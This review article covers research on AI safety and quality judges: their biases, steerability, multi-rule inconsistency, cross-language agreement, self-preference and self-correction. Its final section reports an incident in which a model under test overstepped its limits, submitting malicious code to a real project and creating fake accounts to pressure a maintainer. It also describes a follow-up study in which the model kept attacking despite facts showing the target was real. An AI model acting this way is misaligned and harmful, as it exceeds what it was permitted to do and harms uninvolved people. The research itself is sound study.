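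Newer judges still have these problems. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases and found that even strong judges, including the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several. In October, *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) examined a more recent open model, Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B, on five datasets of human preferences. It checked whether the judge's confidence was systematically too high or too low depending on answer order, relative length, and whether an answer came from the judge's own model family. It found strong evidence of such errors in nine of 14 combinations of dataset and bias. This wasn't a controlled experiment, because longer answers also tend to differ in content, and the researchers say it doesn't establish what causes the errors.

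### Explaining new terms to a judge

A judge may also need to respond to information that its training didn't cover. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested this with 13 judges, three of them fine-tuned for safety, on data in English, French, Japanese, Arabic and Korean. In the main experiments, the judges labelled users' requests as safe or unsafe. The researchers report similar results when the judges assessed chatbots' answers.

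They define context-sensitivity as the share of verdicts that change when the judge receives an explanation of something in the text. Let $f(x_i \mid s)$ be the judge's verdict on text $x_i$ under safety policy $s$, and let $c_i$ be the explanation. For $N$ texts,

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i, c_i \mid s) \neq f(x_i \mid s)\}$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{\dots\}$ is 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they match. The formula doesn't distinguish improvements from new mistakes, so the researchers also measured F1 against human labels.

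Professional annotators wrote most of the test material. One set contains 194 English requests that use slang or mention events from after July 2024, close to the training cutoff of many of the judges. For example, "learn Chinese" can be an insult to an underperforming athlete, implying that they will end up playing in China. Giving the judges explanations of the new terms raised their F1 by 0.06 on average, or about 10%. With this help, some smaller models performed nearly as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

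The explanations raised average F1 by 0.06, or 10%, which is useful but still leaves many errors. These figures imply an average F1 of roughly 0.6 without the explanations, compared with 0.48 for flagging every request. The effect varied by model, from a gain of 0.09 for GPT-OSS to a slight loss for Qwen3. Explanations of unrelated terms did little harm.

In a second set, which had 779 requests in the other four languages, explaining regional terms did not consistently help. The judges could probably interpret most of those terms already. Their verdicts changed about twice as often on the new slang as on the regional terms, and more often when a request contained rare words. A familiar phrase with a new meaning is therefore a particular risk. No judge's verdict on the "learn Chinese" request changed when the phrase was explained.

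### Changing the definition of "unsafe"

Alloula and colleagues also tested steerability, the share of verdicts that change when the judge receives a new safety policy $s'$ in place of $s$:

$$\text{Steerability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i \mid s') \neq f(x_i \mid s)\}$$

Their standard policy covers misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, and violence and hate. It treats neutral information on these subjects as safe, except for child sexual abuse. They also wrote two variants, Policy A and Policy B. Policy A treats everything about self-harm as safe and everything about sex as unsafe. Policy B treats any mention of the five subjects as unsafe, so even a request for self-harm support resources would count as unsafe. The annotators had recorded each request's subject and severity, so the researchers could work out the correct label under each policy.

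On the multilingual requests, more than 15% of verdicts should have changed under the new policies, but judges changed only about 5% on average. Their accuracy fell by up to 15 points. When the researchers removed the standard policy from the prompt, accuracy changed by no more than about two points. The judges seem to have relied on a definition of safety learned in training, which was close to the standard policy. If a developer's policy is also close to that definition, a judge can agree well with annotators even if it ignores the policy in its prompt.

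To check whether the judges could follow new definitions, Alloula's team declared ball sports unsafe and everything else safe. Most judges then correctly classified more than 95% of a set of answers about sports and other subjects. Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron Safety Guard, two of the fine-tuned judges, did much worse. The researchers then applied the same rule to the multilingual requests, which are all safe under it. Most judges labelled them all safe, but the Claude models, Nemotron and a small model called Tiny Aya still flagged more than 15% as unsafe.

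Most judges can therefore apply a strange definition, but they have trouble when a new policy contradicts what they learned about real harms. This resistance can be desirable, since a guard model that labeled abuse as safe when instructed to would be easy to misuse. Its developers may have trained it to resist such instructions. But a judge that can't apply a hospital's stricter policy is unsuitable for that hospital.

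In another experiment, judges sorted requests into categories 1 and 2 instead of "safe" and "unsafe", using the same definitions. Steerability more than doubled under the changed policies. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) for the multilingual set, where guessing would score 50%.

| Policy and text judged | "Safe" and "unsafe" | "1" and "2" |
|---|---|---|
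| Standard policy, requests | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Policy A, requests | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| Policy B, requests | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Policy B, requests with answers | 68.4% | 49.4% |

With neutral labels, judges regained all the accuracy they had lost on requests under policy A, but in the last row their accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Across all the datasets, judges did better with neutral labels in eight of the ten comparisons under changed policies. Verdicts can evidently change without becoming more accurate. For example, a judge might get all 100 verdicts right under the old policy, and 15 of them should change under the new one. If it changes 15 others instead, its steerability looks perfect, but 30 of its verdicts are wrong. Developers should count correct and incorrect changes separately.

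Besides changing the labels, the neutral prompt set out a separate condition for each subject, whereas the original defined low and high severity. The format of the verdict may matter too. Möller and Ostermann (2026) report that the same model gives systematically different scores when it answers with a rating from 1 to 5 instead of true or false. The experiment therefore supports trying neutral labels and testing the result, but it doesn't prove that the word "unsafe" caused the problem.

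*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found the opposite problem in four judges of AI agents' behaviour. Cosmetic rewrites of a policy changed their verdicts about as much as real rule changes did. Alloula's team tried three rewordings of their own prompt and found that most judges' accuracy stayed about the same. Both results could be right, because accuracy can hold steady while some verdicts change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. The judges and tasks also differed.

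The evidence is mixed on whether a judge would follow a rule that a developer adds against giving aspirin to children. The judge might adopt the rule as easily as the ban on ball sports, because it is unlike the harms that safety training emphasises. Or the judge might treat it like policy B and keep passing calm, factual advice that breaks the rule. The developer can find out by testing the judge with and without the rule on answers that the rule should affect and some that it shouldn't.

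Accuracy, context-sensitivity and steerability were largely unrelated across the 13 judges, so choosing the judge that agrees best with people doesn't ensure that it will respond to context or changed rules as intended. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the most accurate judge in Korean, though only seventh in Japanese, and was among the least steerable. GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable.

### One rule among 57

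Real policies often contain dozens of rules, which creates a different problem. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, November 2026) studies judges that check answers against part of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. In one case, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot replies that it is generally safe for short-term use and suggests trying it for a few weeks, but doesn't recommend asking a doctor.

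Claude Haiku 5.5 judged this answer against a single rule, which tells chatbots to provide information without giving regulated advice, and found a violation. It then judged the same answer against all 57 rules, including that one, and found no violation.

Liao's team call this multi-rule inconsistency. A judge that applies each rule consistently should find a violation of the whole set exactly when it finds a violation of at least one rule checked alone. Judges instead tended to miss violations when given the larger set, and this accounted for almost all the inconsistencies. Every model tested became more inconsistent as the rule set grew. Adding rules to make a policy more complete could therefore weaken enforcement of the existing rules.

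When a judge's verdict on a rule changes once it sees the other rules, the inconsistency alone doesn't show which verdict is better. The other rules may create an exception or affect how the judge should read that one. In another case, a user who feels tipsy asks whether to take over from a much drunker driver, and the chatbot says yes. GPT-OSS-120B said this encouraged illicit behaviour when it checked that rule alone, but said it encouraged safe behaviour when it checked all 57 rules. People could disagree about that answer. The melatonin case is harder to excuse, because the judge's reasoning mentioned a possible missing safety disclaimer but still found no clear violation.

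Checking every rule separately avoids the inconsistency, but it takes 57 calls to the judge instead of one, and false alarms add up. With a 1% false alarm rate per check, 57 independent checks would flag about 44% of harmless answers. A practical compromise is to check the few most serious rules separately and the rest together, after measuring the false alarm rate on answers from the system being judged.

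### Different criteria and languages

An ideal judge would reach the same verdict on an answer and its translation. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on English answers and machine translations into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. One group of 300 questions asked for regulated advice, such as financial advice, or for automated decisions about people, and another 56 questions involved violence, crime and similar harms. The judges answered yes or no on six criteria: whether the response was safe, was helpful, refused the request, explained itself, gave warnings and took account of culture.

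The table shows how well each judge agreed with itself on safety across the six languages, measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

| Judge | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Command A | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o-mini | undefined | 0.50 |

Raw agreement was at least 80% in every case. GPT-4o-mini reached 100% on the advice questions by giving the same safety label to every answer in every language, which leaves alpha undefined. Command A's alpha was 0.09 despite raw agreement of 98.7%, because nearly all its labels were the same.

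The judges also disagreed with each other far more about advice than about violence. On the English answers, alpha between the six judges for safety was 0.60 in the violence group but −0.04 in the advice group, which is no better than chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice answers unsafe, explaining that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges were more permissive. The instructions didn't specify whether giving such advice was unsafe, so each judge seems to have applied its own definition. Within the violence group, alpha was 0.90 for whether an answer refused the request, which is easy to see in the text, but 0.03 for cultural sensitivity.

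These results matter for a chatbot that gives health advice, even though the study didn't focus on medicine. The verdicts were most reliable on obvious harms, but an answer about a child's medicine is more like the advice group. The researchers found that Gemini was better at noticing what an answer contained than what it left out. In one case, it judged a Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings but passed the English original, which also lacked them.

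The team also had a model write ten variants of each advice answer, and the verdicts were again often inconsistent. For safety, alpha ranged from 0.08 for Command A to 0.65 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These variants are a less fair test because some made the recommendation more enthusiastic and others more cautious, and a cautious answer to a financial question may be safer. Machine translation can also change meaning. Unlike Eiras and colleagues, this team did not have people relabel the altered answers, so some of the changed verdicts may have been correct.

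The published figures for agreement between judges on the advice questions are also identical in French and Farsi for all six criteria, probably because of a copying error. The two risk groups differ greatly in every language, so an error here wouldn't affect the main conclusion.

### Clearer rules and further training

Liao and colleagues found that clearer rules and further training of the judge each improved consistency, but instructions to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help. Related work suggests that unclear rules are common. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* tested a panel of five models on 5,000 real-world scenarios, using rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the 56 rules, the judges disagreed in more than half of the scenarios. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues,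 2025) notes that ambiguity arises both in writing rules and in applying them, and that legal systems have institutions for handling it, such as appeals.

Panel disagreement is an easy way to find rules that need rewriting. For example, "flag any answer that recommends aspirin for a child under 16 without mentioning a doctor" is easier to apply than the vague "Do not give regulated advice". Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant similarly suggest asking judges whether an answer contains a specific kind of content, instead of which answer is safer. A narrow rule can still miss harms its writer didn't think of, and each rewrite needs a new check against human labels.

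### Using several judges

Combining judges works best when their biases oppose each other. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant formed a panel from Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and took the majority vote. In their realistic test, answer order had moved win rates towards the first answer by 13 points for Command R Plus and 18 for Llama, and towards the second by 16 points for Claude. This panel was less sensitive to irrelevant cues than their other two panels, one containing all the large models and the other all the small ones, but apologies and answer order still affected it. All three panels agreed with people about as well as the best individual judges did, or better.

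Adding judges is less likely to help when they disagree about what safety means, as Vishnubhotla's judges did on advice. A majority vote then depends mainly on which models the developer included. Defining safety first would be better.

A second model can review the first judge's reasoning. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and four biases. How well a model resisted a bias did not reliably predict how well it corrected that bias in other models. Kimi-K2.5 was the most resistant to several biases but was weak at correcting biased reasoning from Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4o was the best reviewer for three of the biases, including deference to authority, and GLM-5 was the best for sycophancy. Developers therefore have to test the judge and reviewer together.

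Running the same judge several times can help reduce false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports that precision rose from 0.6% to 49% after a team at an education company required repeated runs to agree before flagging an answer, chose a judge model for each task and made the rules less strict.

### Correcting the verdicts afterwards

The largest measured gains come from using human labels to adjust a judge's verdicts. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* represents the content of each of the two answers as a list of numbers, then takes the difference between the lists. A second model receives a compressed version of this difference along with the judge's confidence. It is trained on human preference labels to correct that confidence where it tends to be too high or too low.

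With Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge, the method reduced calibration errors related to answer order by a median of about 64%, to length by 60%, and to the judge's own model family by 46%. The best of the other methods tested reduced them by 36%, 22% and 31%. The method also raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points over the uncorrected judge. Telling the second model which answer was longer reduced length-related errors by a further 32% on average.

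Some of the accuracy gain may have little to do with bias. The second model learns from the answers as well as the judge's confidence, so it can pick up the human raters' preferences, as a reward model does, and their biases too. One of the five datasets consists of safety-oriented prompts, but the researchers counted the more helpful answer as correct, so the improvement there isn't evidence of better safety judgements.

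The correction also needs many labels. The gains were largest on the datasets with tens of thousands of comparisons, and on the two smallest datasets some simpler methods did as well or better. A team building a new health chatbot with a few hundred labelled answers would gain more by showing the judge each pair in both orders and rewriting the judge's vaguest rules. The adjustment in the Microsoft and Yonsei study, which also left the judge unchanged, corrected about 31.8% of the bias-driven changes, according to EconoTimes.

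## Experiments on models judging their own answers

Developers often use the same model to write and check answers because this is cheaper than running a second model. The check is of little use if the model repeats the mistakes it made while writing, or rates its own answers higher than equally good answers from others. Models have become better at finding their own errors on problems with definite answers, but many still favour their own answers to open-ended questions. A model may also take an action even though it classifies that action as harmful when asked.

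### Early experiments with self-rating

Google built self-rating into LaMDA, an early chatbot. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, had crowd workers label replies for whether they were sensible, specific, interesting and safe, then fine-tuned one model both to write replies and to predict those labels. Before answering a user, the model wrote several candidate replies, discarded any with too low a predicted chance of being safe, and ranked the rest by

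$$3P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

A bland reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 scores 3.1, so it ranks below a livelier one with 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3, which scores 3.2. The ranking does not take truthfulness into account. The researchers handled factual claims separately, by training the model to look things up.

Human raters judged about 95% of the fine-tuned model's replies safe, compared with about 88% before fine-tuning. Not all of this improvement came from self-rating, because the fine-tuning also taught the model to write better replies.

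*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models could recognise their own true answers. A model answered questions in subjects such as trivia, arithmetic and coding. The researchers then showed it one of its answers and asked whether the answer was true or false. The probability it gave to "true" was its estimate that the answer was correct. The larger models' estimates were informative, and improved when the model first saw several other answers it had given to the same question. Agreement among those answers is useful evidence, but a model that repeats the same mistake will become more confident in it.

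The same team trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would answer it correctly. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of questions, but the predictions were poorly calibrated on them. Some fine-tuned judges similarly lost accuracy outside their training sets.

Preference tuning made the models' probabilities less trustworthy. On multiple-choice questions, Kadavath's team found that models tuned with RLHF were badly calibrated until the researchers applied a correction called temperature scaling. For a question with two options, this divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant $T$:

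$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Their value of $T$, 2.5, lowers a confidence of 99% to 86%. OpenAI reported a similar problem in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a multiple-choice exam, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.7 percentage points before the final stages of training to 7.4 points afterwards.

Temperature scaling can correct average confidence, but it doesn't change how two-option verdicts rank by confidence. It therefore doesn't help a developer find the wrong verdicts, and the *VERA* judges' stated confidence was nearly useless for finding them.

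### Choosing among one's own answers

If a model can recognise its better answers, it should do better by writing several and choosing one than by writing a single answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested this with 14 models. Each model wrote several answers to a question, then saw them together and picked the best. The researchers compared the quality of its choices with the quality of answers picked at random from the same sets:

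$$\text{advantage} = S_{\text{chosen}} - S_{\text{random}}$$

A random pick is equivalent to writing one answer, so a positive difference means that the model gained something by judging. The tests covered school mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions. These are some of the results:

| Model and test | Random answer correct | Chosen answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, trivia | 37.1% | 20.2% |
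| Llama 2 70B, trivia | 53.2% | 56.4% |
| Llama 2 70B, mathematics | 44.0% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 38.6% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, mathematics | 77.7% | 78.8% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at writing them. In 54 of 56 experiments, the advantage of choosing over writing was not statistically significant. Extra examples and prompts that asked for reasoning didn't change this. Models in the FLAN family, which had a different kind of initial training, didn't show the same weakness.

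The results rule out a large, general advantage, but the method can miss a smaller one. Suppose a model's answers are all right on 40% of questions, all wrong on another 40%, and evenly split on the remaining 20%. Choosing answers at random would score 50%, and a perfect judge would score 60%. If the model picks correctly on 65% of the split questions, it scores 53%. The gain is only three points, even though the model can clearly tell some good answers from bad ones, because its choice affects the score on only a fifth of the questions.

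Some of the reported p-values also look too high. Llama 2 13B gained 1.4 points on trivia, with a reported p-value of 0.07. A gain of this size over the 17,944 questions listed for that test would be significant at the 5% level, regardless of how many individual results had changed. The researchers may have run the test on a smaller sample.

JudgeBench is a fairer test of whether a model can judge its own answers, because each pair contains one right and one wrong answer, both written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored well above chance, so it could recognise many of its own errors, but it missed too many to serve as the only check.

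### Correcting one's own answers

Self-correction requires more than judging an answer, because the model must also replace any error it finds with something better. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review their own answers without outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two.

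When most of a model's answers are already right, there are more answers it could spoil by revising them than answers it could fix. For example, a model might flag 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, then fix half of the flagged wrong answers and spoil half of the flagged right ones.

| Out of 100 answers | 95 right at first | 40 right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers fixed | 2 | 24 |
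| Right answers spoiled | 4.75 | 2 |
| Right after review | 92.25 | 62 |

The same reviewer harms a strong model and greatly improves a weak one. This fits a criticism reported by Jiang and colleagues that many apparent successes of self-correction began with poor initial answers. They also cite work in which models corrected themselves successfully with outside feedback, such as the result of running a program. That feedback reduces both kinds of mistake, because there is little reason to revise code that passes its tests.

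Blanket claims that language models can't correct their own reasoning are now out of date because of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model trained by rewarding correct final answers to problems such as mathematics questions. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition for strong high-school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. As training continued, it spent longer on each problem and went back to check earlier steps more often. The training may also have improved its mathematics in other ways, so the gain doesn't measure self-correction alone.

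Progress is clearest where developers can automatically check final answers and reward the right ones. They can't check in the same way whether advice to a worried parent is clear enough. Several of the newer experiments on self-preference also found that more reasoning doesn't seem to make a model impartial towards its own work.

### Measuring self-preference without mistaking quality for bias

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) used experiments on news summaries to draw attention to models' preference for their own answers. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from others' 73.5% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned weaker models to recognise their own summaries, the models also favoured them more, which suggested that self-recognition leads to self-preference. A rival explanation is that judges favour text that is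 predictable to them, which tends to include their own, so a judge could favour its own answers without recognising them.

Both explanations assume that the preference is unjustified. A judge may rate its own answers higher simply because they are better, so measuring the bias requires some other estimate of their quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a judge gives its own answers with a "gold" score that stands in for their true quality. That removes the advantage of being a good writer, but a judge that is generous to everyone would still appear to favour itself. To rule this out, a researcher also has to measure how generous the judge is to others, as in this example:

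| | Judge's average score | Gold score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own answers | 8.0 | 7.5 | +0.5 |
| Other models' answers | 6.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |

The judge scores its own answers two points higher than other models' answers, but it shows no self-preference, because it overrates both by half a point.

### Twenty judges and answers of equal quality

One way to hold quality constant is to compare only answers that are about equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 general questions. GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer out of 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

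Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones by other models, in both orders. A verdict counted as self-preference only if the model chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, the model also compared pairs written by two other models, and the researchers measured how often it chose a designated one of the two in both orders. Its bias is the difference between the two rates:

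$$\beta = P(\text{chooses own twice}) - P(\text{chooses designated answer twice})$$

| Judge | Own answer | Baseline | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. A model can appear neutral because its choices are inconsistent. Llama 3.2 3B almost never chose the same answer after the order of the two answers was swapped, so the test could not show whether it had a preference. On a separate test with answers of clearly different quality, it was right only 51% of the time.

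Capable judges weren't necessarily neutral either. Of the thirteen models that were right on at least 80% of the clear cases, six favoured their own answers and four favoured others' answers by more than 0.08, and only three fell in between. Yang and colleagues call the six that favoured their own answers "Machiavellian Judges", but the experiment contains no evidence that these models were acting strategically.

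They also say that the baseline removes general preferences for a style or length, which seems wrong. Neither answer in a baseline pair is special, so a judge that always makes the same choice in both orders should pick the designated one about half the time, whatever style it prefers. The baseline therefore corrects for contradictory verdicts but not for preferences about style or length. A judge that prefers long answers and writes long answers would show a large bias even if it favored other models' long answers just as much.

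Errors in the quality scores could also affect the results. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the 0.25-point threshold for treating two answers as equal. If a weak model's answer matches a strong model's on such noisy scores, there is a good chance the weak model's answer was overrated, so a fair judge would often prefer the strong model's. This could explain why some weaker models appear to disfavour their own answers, but not the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose answers scored well.

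To reduce the bias in four of the models that favoured themselves, the researchers had the judge choose between the two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, instead of scoring each answer separately. The answer chosen on most of these criteria won. This lowered the bias by 31.5% on average, but most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The average reduction for the other three was below 20%. Asking judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

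### Criteria that a program can check

An exact answer key avoids the need for other models' opinions. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges on coding problems, where a program had already determined which tests each piece of code passed. The judges had to predict the results. For every judge, the researchers took the tests that the code had failed and measured how often the judge wrongly marked them as passed:

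$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{error rate on its own failures}}{\text{average error rate on unrelated models' failures}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 had the highest ratio of the 12 models, 20.2, but it was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A ratio can be large even when both error rates are low. For instance, error rates of 10% on its own failures and 0.5% on other models' failures would give a ratio of 20.

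GPT-5 writes code well, so its few failures may occur on problems that are hard to judge. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed it. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 in the two hardest groups, 7 in the next and zero in the easiest. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company, the ratio dropped from 6.0 overall to 1.1 in the hardest group. Difficulty therefore explains some, but not all, of the effect.

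Repeated misunderstanding could also explain this without favouritism. If GPT-5 misunderstands a problem, it will write code that solves the wrong problem, and if it makes the same mistake as a judge, it will expect that code to pass. Other models may not share the misunderstanding, so grouping problems by their average difficulty doesn't remove this effect. In either case, a model is least likely to catch the errors it makes itself.

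The effect was much smaller for simple instructions, such as writing a reply without commas. Most judges had ratios slightly above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. Judges favoured their own answers more when they compared two answers directly than when they checked one answer against a list of criteria. A majority vote among five judges from different companies reduced self-preference without eliminating it, as did dropping the criteria on which judges disagreed most. Greater reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference. Yang's results are consistent with this. The reasoning version of one large Qwen model had a bias of 0.124, compared with 0.090 for the ordinary version, but the difference could be due to chance.

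Pombal's team also used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria for good answers. A program can't check criteria such as tone, so they used the majority vote of five judges as the reference. GPT-5 favored its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100, relative to how it scored other models' answers. Gemma 4B favored its own by 10.9 points, and Llama 4 Maverick didn't favor its own.

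GPT-5 may deserve part of its bonus. Two of the five reference judges, Gemma 27B and Llama 4 Maverick, rated GPT-5's answers several points lower than the panel did, after allowing for their usual strictness. If weaker judges overlook some of the merits of GPT-5's answers, the panel's score will be too low. Only medical experts could determine whether it is.

Self-preference was higher on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. This is worrying for health chatbots, because telling a parent when to seek urgent help is among their most important tasks. A model shouldn't be the only judge of whether it has done this.

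### Medical answers ranked by their authors

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, studied newer models on 620 questions that American physicians had asked while treating patients. Eight models answered every question, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank from the other seven judges and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. A result of +1 means that the model ranked its own answer one position higher than the other judges did on average.

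All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. The table compares this with two other measures for five of the models:

| Judge | Extra positions for its own answer | Extra score for its own answer (0–5 scale) | How often it ranked its own answer above a competitor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
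| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The other judges also rated Claude Opus 5's answers highest, so the last column alone does not show that it was the most biased. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than other judges did, yet usually ranked them near the top, presumably because it scored the competing answers even more strictly.

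A difference in ranks is limited by how high the other judges already place an answer. Claude Opus 5's win rate implies that it ranked its own answer 1.04 on average, and the difference of +0.97 implies that the other judges ranked it about 2.01. No answer can rank above 1, so the difference could hardly have been larger, and it can't show that Claude Opus 5 is less biased than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Qwen results have the opposite problem. Other judges placed Qwen 3.8 27B's answers at about position 7 out of 8, so random errors in its own rankings would tend to move them up. If it ranked the answers at random on just one question in eight, its own answer would rise by about 0.3 positions on average, even with no self-preference. Random errors therefore explain the Qwen results as well as self-preference does, though Ansari and colleagues treat the results as evidence that even weak models favour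 their own answers.

Random errors don't explain the results for the two GPT models. Other judges placed GPT-5.6 Sol's answers near the middle, where random errors should largely cancel out, but Sol ranked them almost three positions higher. Only about an eighth of the overall average of 1.22 positions arises because judges that move their own answers up also push everyone else's down.

Sol may have different standards from the other judges and write answers that meet them. Longer answers generally ranked higher, with a doubling in length linked to a rise of 1.3 positions. The effect still averaged 1.26 positions when the judges worked without the five written criteria, so the criteria weren't causing it. Until physicians finish reviewing the answers, the experiment can show that a model's ranking of its own answer differs from the consensus, but not which ranking is closer to good medicine.

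Ansari's team also tested simulated consultations with patients. The effect there was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, and didn't clearly depend on the length of the conversation. A hospital that used one of these models to compare several, including the one doing the judging, would still risk choosing the wrong one.

### The effect of saying "this is yours"

If style explains self-preference, removing the style should remove the preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed style as a factor by having ten models select sentences instead of writing them. Each model picked 20 sentences from a fixed list of 200 as ingredients for a story, and repeated the task 30 times. All ten then scored every selection from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Although every model chose from the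 same list, a simple program could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, but some models had made better selections and some judges were more generous. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for both, the average difference among eight of the judges was effectively zero (0.003 points).

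The first analysis excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores. With those included, the difference was 0.18 points and statistically significant. The exclusion is reasonable because a judge that gives every selection a similar score will overrate its own if they are worse than average, just as random ranking overrates a weak model. A second analysis, which kept all ten judges but allowed each to have a different bias, also found no significant self-preference overall.

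The researchers then told each judge that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. Scores were 0.43 points higher when the label said the selection was the judge's own, whoever had actually made it. Six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, than they gave with no label. Which model had actually made the selection had no significant effect on scores.

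A follow-up with research proposals produced a smaller effect. Labelling proposals as the judge's own raised overall scores by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered feasibility scores. Developers can therefore expect such labels to change a judge's scores, but not always in its favour.

These results may seem to conflict with those of Ansari's team, who found that naming the model that wrote each answer slightly reduced self-preference, by 0.09 positions. The different labels may explain this. A model may not recognize "GPT-5.6 Sol" as its own name, whereas "your own selection" is unambiguous.

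Many self-checking systems tell the model that the answer is its own, for example by asking it to "review your previous answer" in the same conversation. An easy precaution is to present the answer in a new conversation without saying who wrote it. This won't stop the model from repeating a mistake or favouring a familiar style, so a judge model from another company is still preferable for important decisions.

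### Correct judgements and harmful actions

Even an unbiased judgement may have no effect on what a model does next. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model was meant to attack only a simulated target, but it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm.

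Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether that belief explained the attack. On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some copies of this situation, the model continued its task with simulated tools that couldn't reach the internet, while in others it answered direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

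With about four additions, most of Mythos 5's answers stated that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the permitted limits. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. Also adding a section that read "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25 samples, which is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 30%. The explicit ban therefore worked much better than the facts from which the model could have inferred that the attack was wrong, but it was still far from reliable.

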